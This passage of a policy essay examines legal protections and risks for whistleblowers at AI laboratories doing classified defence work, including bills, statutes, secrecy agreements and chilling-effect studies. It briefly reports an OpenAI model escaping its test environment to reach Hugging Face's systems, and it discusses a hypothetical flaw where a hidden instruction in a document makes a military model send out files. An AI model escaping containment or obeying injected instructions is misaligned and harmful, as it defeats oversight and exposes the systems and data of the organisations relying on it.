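The first definition would help the engineer more than SB 53 does, because she would only need to reasonably believe that the laboratory had failed to deal with a specific danger to national security, and would not have to estimate deaths. Sayidali and colleagues give a real example of the gap. During a cybersecurity evaluation this year, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who warned the government beforehand, because the danger was not necessarily illegal.

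A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could take the case to a jury in federal court. A worker who won would get her job back with double back pay, interest, damages and legal costs. No contract or arbitration clause could take these rights away.

The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and supervisors, but not to journalists. It also protects only a "lawful act" and does not mention classified information, so in the example, an engineer who sent the secret result to an uncleared regulator would probably lose its protection.

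Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee handling the bill to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described it as pending on 5 November.

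The defence bill has also moved slowly. A Senate vote to open debate on it failed in July, 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed, and debate had still not begun by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Negotiators could still add the whistleblower text to the final version. Lau and colleagues described that version on 1 December as a target for lawmakers who want to add chip export rules.

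Another possible vehicle is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft with its own whistleblower section. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), it would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Whether that would displace SB 53's protection for employees depends on the final wording. Congress could replace a narrow law with a broader one, or it could weaken the state law and leave the federal one unenforced.

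### Defence contractors and the intelligence exception

The engineer already has some federal protection because her employer works for the Pentagon. Section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code forbids defence contractors from punishing employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or who report gross mismanagement or waste, an abuse of authority or a legal violation connected with a defence contract. She can report to Congress, an inspector general, a court, the officials who manage the contract or a responsible manager, among others.

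Her strongest claim is that the laboratory misled its customer, which could break the law or the terms of the contract. Unlike the AI bill, the list does not include a danger to national security on its own, so she might also have to explain how stolen military files would endanger the public.

If the company retaliates, she has three years to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The department then decides whether to order a remedy. If it refuses or takes too long, she can sue the company and have a jury decide.

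Section 4701 does not apply if the engineer's employer was working for an intelligence agency and either her report concerns that agency's activities or she discovered the problem while doing that work. This exception matters for AI because the NSA is both part of the Pentagon and an intelligence agency. An engineer who reports a flaw in a model is covered if an ordinary Army office uses the model, but probably not if the NSA does.

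She would then depend on another law, section 3234 of title 50, which has protected employees of intelligence agencies since 2014. Congress extended it to contractors' staff in January 2018, too late for Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor when he gave secret documents to journalists in 2013.

| | Section 4701 (defence contractors) | Section 3234 (intelligence contractors) |
|---|---|---|
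| Members of Congress she may tell | Any member, or a representative of a committee | Members of the intelligence committees |
| Who examines retaliation | The Pentagon's inspector general | Inspectors general, under procedures the president sets |
| Suing the employer | Yes, after the inspector general's process | The section provides no such right |

The lack of a right to sue is the largest difference, because a worker who disagrees with an inspector general's finding can only ask for another review inside the executive branch. Lau and colleagues report that President Trump told the military and intelligence agencies in June 2026 to adopt AI faster. If the agencies do, more AI staff will have the weaker protection, possibly without knowing it when they accept the assignment.

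Congress is close to changing this, but the two chambers disagree. On 21 May 2026 the Senate passed, without opposition, a bill that removes the intelligence exception from section 4701 and names intelligence agencies among the bodies it covers (Congress.wiki, 2026). The House passed its own version on 20 July, also without opposition, but it does not cover intelligence contractors, according to FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*.

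The two versions agree on much else. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026) would protect a worker who refuses an order that would break a law related to a contract, and would make clear that officials have no authority to ask a company to retaliate. The second provision is relevant when the government pressures a company. For example, an official who disliked the engineer's report could not properly ask the laboratory to take her off the project.

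The Senate's bill was on the list for the House floor on 30 November, according to Newsroom America. If the House passes it unchanged and the president signs it, the intelligence exception in section 4701 will end.

### Going to Congress

Members of Congress don't need a security clearance to receive secrets, but their staff do, and an employee still has to use a secure channel. Under a 1998 law, an employee or contractor in intelligence work who has an "urgent concern" can take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee can contact the committees directly after getting instructions on how to do so securely.

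The procedure initially failed in 2019. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks after the Justice Department advised that it was not an "urgent concern" under the law. A manager at an AI laboratory could similarly say that an engineer merely disagrees with him about how serious a flaw is.

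Executive Order 14438, which Trump signed on 20 November 2026, is a newer complication. It requires federal contractors to tell the White House and their contracting agency at once when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold whatever officials call privileged. Companies that do not comply may lose their contracts. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) points out that the order does not mention employees or change the laws that protect them.

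Under the order, the engineer could therefore be free to speak even though her employer is not. If she told a committee about the test, the committee would probably ask the laboratory for the report, and the laboratory would have to notify the White House. Officials could then guess that someone inside had talked, and the company would have a reason to find out who. This is more likely now because Democrats take control of both chambers in January and have promised to investigate AI companies.

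### Secrecy agreements, prosecution and court cases

Everyone with a clearance signs a secrecy agreement that lasts for life unless the government releases them. It allows the government to revoke the clearance, claim any money the person earns from a disclosure and seek a court order. Some agreements also require staff to submit their writing for official review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government collect a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without that review, although the government did not claim that the book contained secrets.

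Government secrecy agreements must state that they do not override the right to report to Congress or an inspector general. Senator Grassley's office (2026), discussing a new agreement proposed for federal employees, argued that signers easily forget this statement or never notice it. It warned that such agreements can discourage whistleblowers even if nobody intends it. Grassley wanted the statement placed where employees sign.

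The Espionage Act of 1917 is the main criminal risk. It punishes anyone who deliberately gives information about national defence to a person not entitled to receive it, if they have reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country. Each offence can bring up to ten years in prison. Congress had no classification system in 1917, and the main provision does not mention classification, so a leak could in theory be a crime before the Pentagon classifies the information. In practice, prosecutors nearly always rely on classified material.

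American courts have not accepted the defence that a leak served the public. Reality Winner, who worked for an NSA contractor, was sentenced in 2018 to five years and three months in prison for sending a news site one secret report about Russian hacking of American election systems. An engineer who gave a journalist the secret test could be prosecuted under the same law, even if her warning proved right and the Pentagon withdrew the model.

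If the engineer lost her job and sued, the government could invoke the state-secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The government can do so even if it is not a party to the case. A judge who accepts the claim excludes the secret evidence, and may dismiss the case if neither side can argue it properly without that evidence. In 2005 a federal appeals court dismissed a CIA officer's race discrimination suit on this ground.

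The laboratory's lawyers might say that the engineer was dismissed for poor judgement about the flaw, and she would need the test result to answer them. She could also lose her job without a formal dismissal if the government withdrew her clearance, and courts generally will not review whether a clearance decision was right (*Department of the Navy v. Egan*, 1988).

She could instead sue the company for defrauding the government. The False Claims Act lets a private person bring such a case on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money recovered. The complaint stays secret for at least 60 days while the Justice Department decides whether to take over the case. The law protects her from retaliation, but the department can ask the court to dismiss her case, and the Pentagon might not want a public trial about a model it still uses.

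The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders. Anthropic's employees gained this protection when its shares began trading in November. A report about a classified flaw might be covered if the flaw threatened a large enough share of the company's revenue and the company misled investors about it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

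The best-documented case of an AI company discouraging its staff from speaking out involved exit agreements, not government secrecy. In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and its documents allowed it to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million. After the news site Vox reported on the terms in May, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and it released most former staff from the promise.

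In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them came from conduct that was still legal. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted protection for staff who went public if the other channels failed.

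Six of the letter's 13 signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. This is stronger evidence of fear than the letter's text, because it shows what people did when they had to decide whether to be identified. But the 13 are a small sample, and all of them cared enough to sign.

A more recent case is harder to interpret. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objection to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which account is true. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation in such a case discourages everyone still at the company. They may be right, but their article gives no evidence from current employees.

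### How often whistleblowers win

Figures from the intelligence agencies are old and incomplete, but discouraging. In February 2018, the Daily Beast reported on an unpublished review of 190 retaliation cases at six agencies by the intelligence community inspector general's office. The agencies had found in the whistleblower's favour in one of those cases, which took 742 days.

One success in 190 complaints does not mean that retaliation happened only once, or that the agencies wrongly rejected the other 189. Some were probably weak, and some were still open. The review was never published, so outsiders cannot check how the cases were chosen. The Labor Department's safety agency, which handles many private-sector retaliation complaints and would probably handle those under the AI bill, also upholds only a few percent of complaints, but many of the others end in a settlement.

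An engineer deciding whether to report may care more about the success rate than the reasons for it. Faced with a two-year wait and a small chance of winning, she may keep quiet even if the process would have treated her fairly.

### What people stopped doing after 2013

Snowden's disclosures gave researchers a way to measure a chilling effect, because millions of people learned in the same few days of June 2013 that the government might be watching what they did online. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared page views before and after the disclosures for 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, over a period of 32 months. He chose the articles using a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security monitored. Views fell by about a fifth after June 2013, and a rising trend turned into a falling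 one. Comparison articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same pattern.

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker tracked Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. They asked independent raters which terms might get a person into trouble with the American government. Searches for those terms fell by a few percent compared with the others. Their estimate is smaller than Penney's, perhaps because searching feels more private than reading an article about terrorism, or because the two studies used different terms.

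Both studies have the advantage of observing what people did instead of asking them to explain it. But other events in 2013 could have affected interest in terrorism, and the studies cannot show which individuals changed their behaviour.

Two studies came closer to whistleblowing but relied on self-reports. PEN American Center, a writers' organisation, surveyed 520 American writers in October 2013 and found that 16 percent had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance. The most worried members may have been the most likely to respond. Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union interviewed 46 journalists and 42 lawyers for a 2014 report, and many of the journalists said officials had become more reluctant to talk, even about unclassified matters. That finding is the most relevant to an AI laboratory because it concerns sources, but it rests on the journalists'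 impressions, and the government was also prosecuting leakers unusually often in those years.

None of this measures the effect on AI staff. An engineer may believe that people will be hurt if she stays silent, which gives her a stronger reason to speak than a Wikipedia reader has to open an article, but she also has much more to lose by speaking.

### The outspoken staff of 2026

AI staff did not seem intimidated in 2026, which counts against the claim that designation has silenced the industry. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, several researchers resigned publicly, and former employees testified about the dangers of AI. Employees of OpenAI and Google had already backed Anthropic in court against the Pentagon.

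The subject matter is part of the explanation. A person can argue that companies are building AI too quickly without revealing test results, and that is legal whether or not the government has classified anything. The engineer in the example wants to report a specific flaw in one model, which nobody could legally do in an open letter after classification.

Public cases also cannot show how many people stayed silent, because nobody knows how many had something to report. If 30 employees speak out in a year, they could be three-quarters of the 40 who had serious concerns or 1 percent of 3,000, and the news coverage would look the same. An increase from 30 to 60 would not show that a larger share of worried employees were speaking out, since their number might have grown faster.

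People who report wrongdoing are unlikely to be typical of a firm's workers. Former staff can testify without fear of dismissal, and well-known researchers can quickly find another job. A junior engineer on a work visa or a contractor who rates a model's answers has less protection and gets less attention.

Better evidence may come from SB 53, which requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised summaries of employees' reports each year from 2027. A rise in reports could mean more wrongdoing or more trust in the law. Anonymous surveys would help more if they asked staff whether they had seen a problem and whether they had reported it. Comparing teams that moved to classified work with teams at the same company that did not would show whether secrecy affected reporting.

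### A channel for secrets, and the case for keeping it narrow

In 1999 Congress addressed a similar problem by requiring the Energy Department to protect staff and contractors in its defence programmes who report wrongdoing that involves classified information. To qualify, they must take proper steps to protect the information and report to an approved recipient, such as a member or cleared staffer of an oversight committee, the department's inspector general or the FBI. The department must also help them report safely. The law covers contractors at Oak Ridge, where wartime secrecy once kept workers from choosing a union.

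An AI version could use the same structure, with two changes. The 1999 law mainly covers lawbreaking, mismanagement and false statements to Congress, so an AI law would have to include dangerous flaws that break no rule. Reports would also have to go to people who understand AI. An inspector general's office that investigates contract fraud may be unable to judge whether a hidden instruction in a document can make a model send out files. The independent expert body that the 2024 letter asked for could make that judgment if some of its members had security clearances.

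The engineer may also need a lawyer before she reports anything. Agencies decide whether a whistleblower's lawyer may see classified information, so a government could slow her down by refusing or delaying access. A standing list of cleared lawyers, chosen before any dispute, would remove most of that power.

The security case against a wider reporting channel is serious. Anyone who wants to make a military model leak files could use a report that explains how to do it. Each new recipient is someone a foreign intelligence service can bribe or hack, and an employee who reports wrongdoing may be mistaken about the flaw or about who is allowed to know. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat security at frontier laboratories as a national-security responsibility, not as a private business decision. A government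 that took this view would probably want fewer people to handle sensitive test results.

This argument is strong against giving the result to a newspaper or to hundreds of congressional offices. It is much weaker against telling a few cleared investigators, because the employees who wrote, approved and classified the test already outnumber them. Keeping the result from investigators also creates a security risk. In the example, the Pentagon is using a model that a hostile author can turn against it, and the engineer is trying to tell someone who could switch the model off.
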